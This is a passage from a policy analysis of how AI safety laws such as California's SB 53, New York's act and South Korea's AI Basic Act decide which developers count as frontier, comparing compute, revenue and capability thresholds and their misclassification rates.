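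Grok 4 itself probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher with less than a seventh of Grok 4's estimated compute. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, and that some people suspect it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. Distillation may also have helped DeepSeek, though nobody knows by how much.

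Beyond these two companies, Chinese developers in general seem to be closer to American ones than their compute alone would predict. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold. Given efficiency gains and growing budgets, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods should be 11 to 18 months behind. The comparison is loose because the tenfold figure describes the two countries' total compute, not that of individual developers.

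Benchmark scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI notes some evidence that their developers tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, gives this some support. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8 percent of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max passed none. However, the test is too hard to separate the weaker models, and it covers only one profession. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on a second broad index in July, with 57 points against the leader's 60.

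Only a large error in the general scores would change the labels. DeepSeek, the lowest of the three, is 5.2 points above the cut-off, or over four months of progress at the recent pace. It would stay near-frontier even at the bottom of its 90 percent interval.

New York's clause on distilled models would not have covered DeepSeek either. V4-Pro's estimated compute would cost about $13 million at the prices above, far less than the $100 million in total spending that the act also required.

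California would struggle to collect a fine from a developer in Hangzhou, but people in California can use these companies' models, and some of the risks are documented. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cite tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American ones. If California covered these developers, American companies that build on their models could at least read in a published safety plan what the original developer had checked.

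### Laboratories with investors and few customers

Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resembles the hypothetical Halden Research. It has no product but has raised billions of dollars, enough to pay for many runs of 10^26 operations. If it has started such a run, California imposes only the basic duties on it, as it does on Halden. Nobody outside the company can tell whether exempting it from the heavier duties is an error, because there is no model to evaluate.

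Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, does have scored models. Inkling-Small cleared the September cut-off by 0.17 points, but its interval ran from 147.16 to 151.86, so the company was about as likely to be below the near-frontier cut-off as above it. Inkling-Small also scored higher than the full-sized Inkling, which scored 148.73, although the two intervals overlap.

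Thinking Machines' status also depends on the date. On October 7, 2026, the cut-off rose to 150.29, the score of the model that had set the record a year earlier, and Inkling-Small fell below it. By December the cut-off was 153.06. Unless Thinking Machines has released a better model, leaving it out is now correct, even if its compute and revenue haven't changed.

### Large companies whose own models trail

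Revenue by itself is a poor test because it would cover Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Each earns hundreds of times the threshold, mostly from software, retail, cloud services or chips, and none has a model known to be within a year of the state of the art.

The evidence on Microsoft and Amazon is limited because their latest scored models date from December 2024. Epoch AI prioritizes models that could plausibly be at the frontier, so the lack of newer scores suggests but doesn't prove that neither company has released such a model since. When Epoch AI reviewed large models in mid-2025, its list had no model from either company above even 10^25 operations. If that is still true, SB 53 is right to leave them out. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic don't change this, because SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's total but doesn't treat an investor as the developer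 of another company's model.

Nvidia could soon become the first clear false inclusion. It was spending $6 billion to train Nemotron 4, according to the newsletter The Innermost Loop (2026). That sum may include experiments and data, but at the prices above even a tenth of it would pay for about 4 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 covers a developer from the start of such a run. Nvidia would then be subject to the heavier duties while the best of its scored models was 17 months behind, though the classification would become correct if Nemotron 4 succeeded. New York's original wording covered only developers that "had trained" a frontier model, so it would have covered Nvidia only after the run finished.

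I would not count this as a serious fault in SB 53.

 A developer spending that much may well reach the frontier when the run ends, and early coverage gives the state some warning.

### xAI and its affiliates

xAI has the best-documented run above 10^26 operations, and its revenue status depends on companies that do other things. SpaceX took it over in February 2026, but SB 53 looks at revenue from 2025, when xAI was not yet part of SpaceX.

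SpaceX's takeover of xAI probably didn't change xAI's status, because xAI had already bought the social network X in March 2025, and X earns well over $500 million a year from advertising. SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellite internet may also have counted before the takeover, since Elon Musk controlled both companies.

The act doesn't specify when a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. Suppose a retailer with $10 billion in sales buys a small frontier developer in February 2027. The developer becomes large on the day of the purchase if current affiliates count, but not until January 2028 if only the previous year's affiliates count. A drafter could fix this by specifying the date on which affiliation is determined.

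### Conflicting early counts

Early commentators disagreed about whether SB 53 covered any developer. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that outside analysts estimated only a few models were above the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* said that no current model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above existing training runs.

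The evidence supports Singer and Phillips-Robins. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, released in early 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and rated this among its more precise figures. It also estimated that Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 exceeded 10^26. Even GPT-4, from 2023, was only a factor of five below that threshold, so "several orders of magnitude" greatly overstated the gap.

Singer and Phillips-Robins had weaker evidence for their claim about OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true totals could be above 10^26, but xAI is the only company that was clearly above that level in 2025.

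Brookings also estimated that five to eight companies fell under the law, which can't be right if no model met the threshold. The article named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but left out xAI. Microsoft has no known training run above the threshold. The number of companies may be about right by now, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026.

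### What companies have published and filed

Companies' conduct is only weak evidence of whether the table is right. SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, so California has no official list to compare the table with.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares. Publishing them fits the companies' labels but doesn't show that they consider themselves covered. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions compared date from April and September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and only Anthropic's, from February 2026, is later. The paper also cites a 2025 count by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of twelve published safety policies. Only a handful of models had crossed 10^26 operations by then, so several of those companies must have had other reasons to publish,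 such as the voluntary commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024.

New York's registration of large frontier developers will provide a better check. The state opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, and these developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. It is unknown which companies have registered so far.

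Registration could reveal how much compute a developer has used. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are known to earn over $500 million, so if one of them registers because the law requires it, it in effect confirms a training run above 10^26 operations. If Safe Superintelligence doesn't register, outsiders learn nothing about its compute, because its lack of revenue would exempt it anyway.

### How firm the labels are

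Errors in compute and a stricter yardstick affect the labels for SB 53's combined test differently. On September 1, a six-month yardstick would have required a score of 156.22, the record GPT-5.3 Codex set in February.

| Developer | Label with a one-year yardstick | If the compute estimate is wrong by a factor of three | If the yardstick is six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Right | Depends on models after GPT-5 | No change |
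| Anthropic | Right | False exclusion if Opus 4 is its largest run and the estimate is too high | No change |
| Google | Right | Borderline if the estimate is too high | No change |
| xAI | Right | No change | False inclusion |
| Meta | Probably right | Right if the Behemoth estimate is too low | Probable false inclusion |
| Alibaba | False exclusion | No change | No change |
| DeepSeek | False exclusion | No change | Right |
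| Moonshot | False exclusion | No change | No change |
| Thinking Machines | Probable false exclusion | No change, because revenue exempts it | Probably right |
| Mistral | Probably right | No change | No change |

Nvidia's label still depends on Nemotron 4 in both cases, and Microsoft, Amazon and Safe Superintelligence remain unknown.

The threshold would still misclassify the Chinese developers if their training compute were three times the estimates. To reach 10^26 operations, DeepSeek's largest estimated run would have to be 10 times as big, Moonshot's 17 times and Alibaba's 7 times. Newer models are more likely to change those classifications. Alibaba's estimate is from September 2025, and if its runs grew fivefold in a year, as runs at the frontier do, it would have reached about 7.5 × 10^25 by September 2026. If it crossed the threshold, its revenue would immediately make it a large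 frontier developer.

The six-month labels are much less stable. xAI missed the cut-off by 0.07 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score. Google, Alibaba and Moonshot passed by about a point or less, and four days later the cut-off rose to 158.55, above all three of their scores. Without a new release, only OpenAI and Anthropic would then have counted as near-frontier. The labels also depend on the choice of index. In July, the six developers that Artificial Analysis placed at the frontier included Moonshot and Meta but not Google.

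With a one-year yardstick, the September labels for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the three Chinese developers don't depend on such small differences, because each developer was at least five points above the cut-off. If a legislature wanted to cover only developers within six months of the leader, its list would have to change almost monthly, and a company could join or leave it because a rival had released a model six months earlier.

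## Combining several indicators

SB 53 combines two indicators, but on the September data it still leaves out at least three near-frontier developers. Adding more indicators may make the rule better or worse, depending on how it combines them and whether they tend to misclassify the same companies.

A rule can combine indicators in four ways. It can cover only developers that meet every condition (an "and" test), any developer that meets at least one (an "or" test), or any developer that meets a set number, such as two of six. It can also give points for each indicator and cover developers whose total reaches a cut-off.

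### If the errors are independent

Suppose a test catches 90 percent of near-frontier developers and wrongly catches 10 percent of the others. A second test has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's. A law that covers only developers that meet both tests would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of near-frontier developers and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the others.

If meeting either test is enough for the law to apply, the law misses a near-frontier developer only when both tests miss it. This happens 1 percent of the time, so the law covers 99 percent of near-frontier developers. It exempts another company only when both tests exclude that company, which happens 81 percent of the time, so it wrongly covers 19 percent of other companies.

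With three such tests and a rule that requires any two, a developer can meet all three or exactly two, and there are three ways to meet exactly two. The law then catches

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 percent

of near-frontier developers and

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.8 percent

of the others. The table applies these rates to an industry with 10 near-frontier developers and 100 others.

| Rule | Near-frontier developers caught | Others wrongly caught | False exclusions | False inclusions |
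|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% | 1.9 | 1 |
| Either of two | 99% | 19% | 0.1 | 19 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.28 | 2.8 |

Each two-test rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in which kind they are more willing to tolerate. By the table's figures, "either" beats "both" only if a false exclusion does more than ten times as much harm as a false inclusion, and it beats "two of three" only if a false exclusion does more than 90 times as much harm.

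As the list of tests grows, the number a developer must meet to be covered should rise too. With six independent tests of the same quality, requiring any two would catch nearly every near-frontier developer. But it would also wrongly catch 11.4 percent of the others, more than a single test does, because each extra test is another chance to meet a condition by accident. Requiring any three would wrongly catch only 1.6 percent and still catch 99.9 percent of near-frontier developers.

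A drafter can also loosen each condition when joining them with "and". If two independent tests each cover 98 percent of near-frontier developers and 25 percent of other developers, requiring both covers about 96 percent and 6 percent. This is better on both counts than a test that covers 90 percent of near-frontier developers and 10 percent of the others.

### Indicators that fail together

Compute, cost and revenue are closely related because all three track money. The cost of a training run is the number of operations times the price per operation, and a developer pays for it from sales or from investors. A rich company with a mediocre model can therefore exceed all three thresholds, while a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply can fall below them all. DeepSeek may be an example of the latter, since its V4-Pro falls far short of both a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a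 cost threshold of $100 million.

To see how much this matters, suppose instead that 8 percent of near-frontier developers reached the frontier cheaply and fail every money-based test. The other 92 percent pass each test 97.8 percent of the time, independently, so each test still catches 90 percent of near-frontier developers. Suppose also that 8 percent of other companies are rich enough to pass every test, and the rest pass each one 2.2 percent of the time, so each test still wrongly catches 10 percent of these companies overall.

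| Rule | Caught, independent errors | Caught, shared errors | Wrongly caught, independent errors | Wrongly caught, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 81% | 88.0% | 1% | 8.0% |
| Either of two | 99% | 92.0% | 19% | 12.0% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 91.9% | 2.8% | 8.1% |

An "or" test now adds two percentage points to the share of near-frontier developers caught, down from nine. Adding more financial tests wouldn't help, because 8 percent of these developers fall below the threshold on all of them. The 8 percent figure is invented, but more tests would miss these developers whatever their share.

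Long official lists of indicators can contain less information than they seem to, because the indicators can overlap. Bommasani and colleagues describe the criteria that the EU's AI Act gives officials for models outside its main compute threshold. These include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, and the cost, duration and energy use of training. For an ordinary dense model, the parameters and the amount of data are enough to calculate training compute. Duration, energy and cost mostly follow from how many chips ran and for how long. Treating these as separate indicators would largely count the same thing several times. The list also includes benchmark results and numbers of users, which are more useful because they can contradict the compute figure.

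An unrelated indicator helps only if the rule gives it enough weight. Suppose a capability test with independent errors replaces one of the three money tests. A two-of-three rule would then catch 91.6 percent of near-frontier developers, about the same as before, because a developer that reached that level cheaply would pass the capability test but still fail both money tests. A rule that covered developers meeting either one money test or the capability test would catch 99 percent, but would also wrongly catch 19 percent of other developers.

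Adding SB 53's revenue condition to its compute threshold can only narrow coverage, because a developer must meet both. The revenue condition can remove a false inclusion, such as a company with $30 million in sales that repeats a three-year-old run of 10^26 operations. It can also create a false exclusion, as it does for Halden Research, the invented laboratory with a huge model and no sales. But it can't correct one. A near-frontier developer that used 10^25 operations falls below the compute threshold whatever its revenue. The cost conditions in SB 1047 and New York's original act couldn't correct false exclusions either. To do that, a law has to lower a threshold or give developers another way to qualify.

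### Weighted scores

In a weighted score, each indicator x has a weight w, and the law covers a developer if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ K

where K is the cut-off. If every indicator is worth one point when a developer meets it and nothing otherwise, a cut-off of 1 gives an "or" test, a cut-off of n gives an "and" test, and anything in between gives a required count. The score adds something new only when indicators can take values between and beyond these, so that a very high figure on one can make up for a low figure on another.

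A points system lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another, which can be good or bad. Suppose a law gives 50 points for every 10^26 operations in a developer's largest run and 50 points for every $500 million in revenue, with a cut-off of 100. Halden, with 4 × 10^26 operations, gets 200 points and comes under the law despite having no revenue. But Orrin Industries, the invented shipping and insurance group with $40 billion in revenue, gets 4,000 points and would come under the law even if it had never trained a model. Capping each indicator at 75 points would exclude companies that train nothing, but it would also exclude Halden, which would have only 75 points. Capping only revenue would exclude companies that train nothing and keep Halden in, but Orrin's subsidiary, with its outdated model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, would still be wrongly included with 130 points.

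Bank regulators use a weighted score to find the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, sorts its indicators into five categories: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. It calculates each large bank's share of the total for a worldwide sample, combines the shares within each category, and gives each category a weight of 20 percent. A bank with category shares of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 2.5 percent would score 1.5 percent, or 150 basis points. Banks above the cut-off of 130 basis points must hold extra capital, which rises in steps with the score. The committee caps the replaceability category to stop it dominating the total, and supervisors can add a bank below the cut-off if they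 explain why.

A similar score for AI developers would change as the rest of the industry changed, like a compute threshold tied to the largest run. Calculating it would require figures from companies that turn out not to be covered, because every share depends on the total. The choice of categories would matter more than the exact weights. A score that gave equal weight to compute, training cost, research spending, capital and revenue would in effect measure only money.

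### California's two-of-six proposal

A ballot initiative filed in California in December 2025 used a required count in a much stricter law than SB 53. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, set out the amended text of initiative 25-0034 in January. A company had to meet three conditions to count as a "Frontier AI Company":

- it had its main frontier AI research operation in California, or at least 100 people there working mainly on frontier AI
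- it met at least two of six measures of scale
- it had AI systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would define.

The six measures of scale were:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Market valuation, if AI is a substantial part of the company's value or operations | More than $10 billion |
| Capital raised for AI development | More than $1 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | More than $500 million |
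| Yearly revenue from AI-enabled products or services | More than $500 million |
| Operations used in training | More than 10^26, unless the commission changed the figure |
| Employees worldwide in AI research, development, safety or deployment | More than 500 |

The scale condition handles two of the invented companies better than SB 53 does. Halden meets the condition despite its lack of revenue, because it meets the compute and capital measures. Orrin doesn't meet the condition if it spends less than $500 million a year on AI research, because its old model for drafting insurance replies meets only the compute measure.

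Tarn Labs, the efficient start-up with 60 employees, is harder to cover. Its second model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which meets one of the six measures. Unless investors value Tarn above $10 billion, it meets no other measure and is not covered. Its first model, with 4 × 10^25 operations, would have met none. To cover a company like Tarn, a drafter would need to add an indicator that doesn't depend on spending.

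All six measures track money or things that money buys, and a single event can satisfy two of them. If investors pay $1.1 billion for a tenth of a young AI company, the deal values the company at $11 billion, and that one funding round satisfies both the capital and the valuation measures. A start-up that raises money on such terms therefore meets the "two of six" test without having to satisfy any of the other four measures.

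The capability condition should have corrected this, but its interim version was weak. Until the commission wrote its own definition, a system would have qualified by meeting any one of three criteria: using more than 10^26 operations in training, passing three of five kinds of professional examination, or working on complex tasks on its own for more than 48 hours. The examinations included those for lawyers, doctors and accountants, and by 2026 many models well behind the frontier could probably pass three of the five. The compute criterion also repeated one of the scale measures, so a single training run could satisfy the interim capability condition and half of the scale condition.

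The other conditions would have excluded some developers and systems regardless of their scores on the scale measures. The initiative did not cover a developer with its main laboratory in Hangzhou and few staff in California, however many Californians used its models. It also exempted systems whose developer had released the weights (the trained parameters) under an open license, although a company already under the law would have had to assess the risks before releasing them.

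Errors would have mattered more than under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) wrote that the commission could have fined companies up to 20 percent of their California revenue for certain violations and, in limited circumstances, delayed expansions of their systems' capabilities. Some executives could have faced prison.

The measure never went to a vote. Its proponent, Alexander Oldham, got permission to collect signatures on February 4, 2026, and needed 546,651 by August 3, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). He withdrew it about three weeks later, and Hackeling notified county election officials on February 26 in *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026). Oldham says OpenAI pressured him into dropping this and another AI measure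 after it came out that he is the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). He says he wrote both measures himself, with legal help from chatbots. The withdrawal was political, so it is not evidence about whether a two-of-six test would work.

### South Korea's criteria trigger separate duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, has criteria for compute, revenue and users. *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a guide to the act by the law firm Shin & Kim, shows that these criteria belong to different articles with different duties. They are not one composite test, though a quick summary can make them look like one.

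| Duty | Articles | Who owes it | Criteria | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the model's risks and report the results to the government | Act 32, decree 24 | Developers | At least 10^26 training operations; state-of-the-art technology; potential for broad and serious effects on basic rights | All three |
| Appoint a representative in South Korea | Act 36, decree 29 | Foreign AI companies with no address or office there | 1 trillion won in yearly revenue; 10 billion won in yearly AI-service revenue; or a daily average of one million South Korean users over three months | Any one |

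The won amounts equal about $662 million and $6.6 million, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A foreign company must also appoint a representative if the government has fined it for ignoring a corrective order.

Revenue therefore has no bearing on the safety duty. A foreign company with $8 million in AI revenue and a small model needs a local representative, but it doesn't have to run the safety program for large models. A South Korean laboratory with no revenue would owe the safety duty if its model met the other three criteria. This division makes sense because appointing a representative is a small burden, so a broad "or" test does little harm if it includes a few companies unnecessarily. The safety duty is much more demanding. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists quarterly updates to risk assessments, a dedicated incident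 team, and a report to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident. A narrow "and" test is easier to defend for such duties.

South Korea's test may be too narrow, however. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed in January that no model in South Korea or abroad met the safety criteria. Epoch AI had by then estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used more than 4 × 10^26 operations. Either the government counted compute differently, or it thought that xAI's models failed one of the other two conditions. Those conditions are vague enough to allow that. "State-of-the-art technology" could mean the single best model, anything within a year of it, or any model built with current methods. When a test requires a model to meet every condition, a company that clearly exceeds the compute threshold can still use a vague condition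 to argue that it isn't covered.

The act does have one feature worth copying, which is that the government can change the compute threshold from 10^26 to another figure without asking the legislature to amend the act. The act applies the safety duty to systems whose training compute exceeds "a certain standard", as Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) paraphrases it, and leaves the number to a decree. The ministry released a draft of that decree for public comment in September 2025, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

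### Three combined tests on the same developers

The next table applies three combined tests, and SB 53's test for comparison, to the fourteen developers from the previous section. All labels are for September 1, 2026, and use the one-year yardstick. "Two of six" uses the initiative's measures of scale but not its conditions on location and capability. The last test covers a developer with either a run above 10^26 operations or a score within a year of the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

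| Developer | SB 53's test | 10^26 operations or $500 million | Two of six | 10^26 operations or capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Anthropic | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Google | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| xAI | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Meta | Probably right | Right | Right | Right |
| Alibaba | False exclusion | Right | Right | Right |
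| DeepSeek | False exclusion | Unknown | Unknown | Right |
| Moonshot | False exclusion | Unknown | Unknown | Right |
| Thinking Machines | Probable false exclusion | Unknown | Right, barely | Right, barely |
| Nvidia | Depends on Nemotron 4 | False inclusion | False inclusion | Depends on Nemotron 4 |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Probable false inclusion | Probable false inclusion | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | Probable false inclusion | Probable false inclusion | Unknown |
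| Mistral | Probably right | Probably right | False inclusion | Probably right |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Covered, perhaps wrongly | Unknown |

Counting probable labels with the firm ones gives these totals:

| Test | Right | False exclusions | False inclusions | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's test | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10^26 operations or $500 million | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
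| Two of six | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 10^26 operations or capability | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

**Compute or revenue.** Changing SB 53's "and" to "or" definitely removes one false exclusion, Alibaba, but creates three false inclusions. The rule would cover DeepSeek and Moonshot only if their revenues exceed $500 million, and neither has disclosed its revenue. As with a test of revenue alone, the count makes this rule look better than it is because it includes only AI developers. A drafter would have to limit the rule to companies that train general-purpose models.

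Requiring companies to meet two of the six measures removes two false exclusions, Alibaba's and Thinking Machines', but creates four false inclusions. The test covers laboratories that depend on investors' money. By widely reported figures, Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, which meets the capital and valuation measures without any revenue. Safe Superintelligence qualifies in the same way. But so does Mistral, which raised about $2 billion that year at a valuation of nearly $14 billion and was 20 months behind the state of the art in September. These two measures can't distinguish Thinking Machines from Mistral because investors were betting on what both companies might build later. The other three false inclusions, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, easily meet the spending and staff measures.

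The initiative's location condition would have excluded Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and probably Mistral, because all four do most of their research abroad. This would have removed one false inclusion but restored at least one false exclusion.

**Compute or capability.** The last test removes all four false exclusions and creates no known errors. This result is partly circular, because the index used in the test also determines which developers count as near-frontier, so the test can't exclude any of them. The column shows the most that a perfect capability test could add.

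A different index gives a fairer picture of how combining indicators can help. Suppose a law had covered developers that Artificial Analysis placed at the frontier in July or that had used more than 10^26 operations. The index would have added Moonshot, which the compute condition alone would have missed, and the compute condition would have kept Google, which the index left out. Two measures of money rarely correct each other's mistakes in this way.

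A two-of-three rule with compute, revenue and capability loses part of this benefit, although it looks safer. It classifies seven developers correctly and makes no known errors, because Alibaba qualifies through revenue and capability, while Nvidia, on present evidence, meets only the revenue condition. The other seven developers remain undecided. Whether the rule covers DeepSeek and Moonshot would again depend on their revenue, as it would for any developer that reaches the frontier with little compute.

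User numbers are also fairly independent of training costs, since a model that was cheap to train can become popular. But Microsoft and Amazon offer AI features to a very large number of customers, partly using models that other companies trained. A "compute or users" test would therefore probably repeat the false inclusions of the revenue test. Those inclusions would be correct if a legislature wanted to cover products that many people depend on.

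Loosening a condition inside an "and" test also has mixed results. Anthropic's framework joins a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations to a revenue or spending test. This would correct the omission of Alibaba, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek would narrowly miss the threshold at 9.7 × 10^24, a gap well within the error of the estimate, and Moonshot would miss it at 5.8 × 10^24. The framework would also wrongly include Nvidia, because one of its 2024 models used 1.8 × 10^25 operations and the company is spending $6 billion on the next.

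### The price of more indicators

Every additional indicator needs a definition, a way to measure it and somebody to check the result. SB 53 relies on a compute total and a revenue figure that the developer's accountants already have. The initiative's scale condition would have required up to six numbers, several of them hard to establish. A private company has a market price only when it sells shares, and the last price may be a year old. "AI-enabled products" could mean a chatbot subscription or almost everything a software company sells. An engineer who spends half the week on AI might or might not count as one of the 500 employees. The new commission would have had to decide every year who was covered, among other tasks, and the Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

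How much these disputes matter depends on the rule. Suppose a developer truly meets two conditions and has an independent 10 percent chance of successfully disputing each one. Under an "and" test it has a 19 percent chance of escaping, because one success is enough. Under an "or" test it has to win both disputes, and the chance falls to 1 percent. Under a two-of-six test, a company that meets all six measures would have to win five disputes to escape, but a company that meets exactly two would have to win only one, as under an "and" test.

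An "or" test, which covers any developer that crosses at least one of several thresholds, would also make deliberate avoidance harder. A developer can avoid SB 53's heavier duties by keeping its reported revenue below $500 million, however capable its models are. Under an "or" test, it would have to stay below every threshold.

The two rules also differ in when a developer learns whether it is covered. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations knows before training begins that it will meet the compute condition. That is enough to be covered under "compute or capability", but under "compute and capability" it has to wait until it can test the finished model. A developer whose run stays below the compute threshold knows from the start that "compute and capability" won't cover it, but under "compute or capability" it has to wait for the test results.

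Small and growing companies lose the most certainty about whether they are covered. OpenAI or Google would have met most of the initiative's measures by a wide margin, and no plausible change in a single measure would have affected either company's status. A start-up with 480 AI employees and $900 million in capital could have crossed two thresholds in one month by closing a funding round and hiring another team. The capability threshold could also have changed while the company stayed the same. Oldham's text required the commission to review that threshold at least once a year and allowed emergency changes that took effect on publication. Companies newly covered because of a revision had 90 days to comply.

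Even in South Korea, where a decree and official guidelines explain the criteria, critics say it remains unclear who has which duties, as 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The confusion is mainly about "high-impact" AI, which the act defines by its use in fields such as health care and lending, and much less about the compute threshold. Companies can generally plan around a number more easily than around a description of possible effects.

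Brundage and colleagues mention two ways to limit the trade-off. A law could set one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, with any one of them sufficient, so that a specialized biological model would qualify without scoring well at everything else. It could also let regulators with technical knowledge grant quick exemptions. Suppose two independent tests joined by "or" catch 99 percent of near-frontier developers and 19 percent of the others. If officials then exempt four-fifths of the wrongly covered companies and mistakenly exempt one in fifty of the covered near-frontier developers, the law covers 97 percent of near-frontier developers and 3.8 percent of the others. Those results are nearly as good as an ideal two-of-three rule's, but they depend on the regulator hiring people who can judge a model quickly and well.

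## Capability tests, research spending and official designation

The "compute or capability" test appeared to make no errors only because it measured capability with the same index used to check its results. A legislature that wants a capability test has to specify which abilities count, who measures them and when. It could instead base the test on a developer's research budget, or let officials decide case by case.

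### Defining the frontier by capability

The main definition in President Biden's 2023 order was based on capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that it covered broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. The order's better-known threshold of 10^26 operations, which the states later adopted, was only a placeholder.

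The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, argues for a return to defining frontier AI by capability. Two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold because of better training methods, distillation and long reasoning at answer time. The think tank wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on the abilities that could lead to catastrophe. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The think tank worries about covering too many models as well as too few. It cites a projection by Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, although no model had done so when the 2023 order adopted that threshold.

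The proposal leaves the hardest part, choosing a test and a passing score, to CAISI. California's SB 1047 was a little more specific. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers could apply this clause before training because it depended on expected performance. But it compared every future model with those of 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, 1.25 × 10^25 operations would have been enough to match them by 2026, and the clause would have covered more and more models far behind the frontier.

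After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with the $100 million cost condition. Bullock and colleagues point out that the original clause added models to those covered by the compute threshold, while the cost condition removed some.

A capability test cannot be applied until a model exists, unless the law uses a forecast like the one in SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this is especially serious because dangerous behavior may first appear during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to establish. They also consider the approach circular, because much of the reason for regulating these developers is to learn which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, yet the law would need those answers before it could apply to anyone.

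The strongest objection to a law that covers only developers whose models show a dangerous ability is that it gives developers a reason not to look for one. A company that never tests its model on biology has no results to report and may have no obligations under such a law. Compute and revenue thresholds avoid this problem because companies count their chips and sales for other reasons.

The result of a test also depends on how the testers set up the model. If a law set its threshold at eight-hour tasks in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, it would exempt the best models when tested with 2.5 million tokens but cover them when tested with 50 million. Prompts, software tools and the use of other models also matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass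 a test alone even though the two could be dangerous together.

### Turning capability into expected harm

Companies already set their own capability thresholds, but Anterola and colleagues found that these differ widely and often rest on private tests that outsiders can't check. In the versions they compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

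To put such thresholds in a common unit, Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

E = N × P × h

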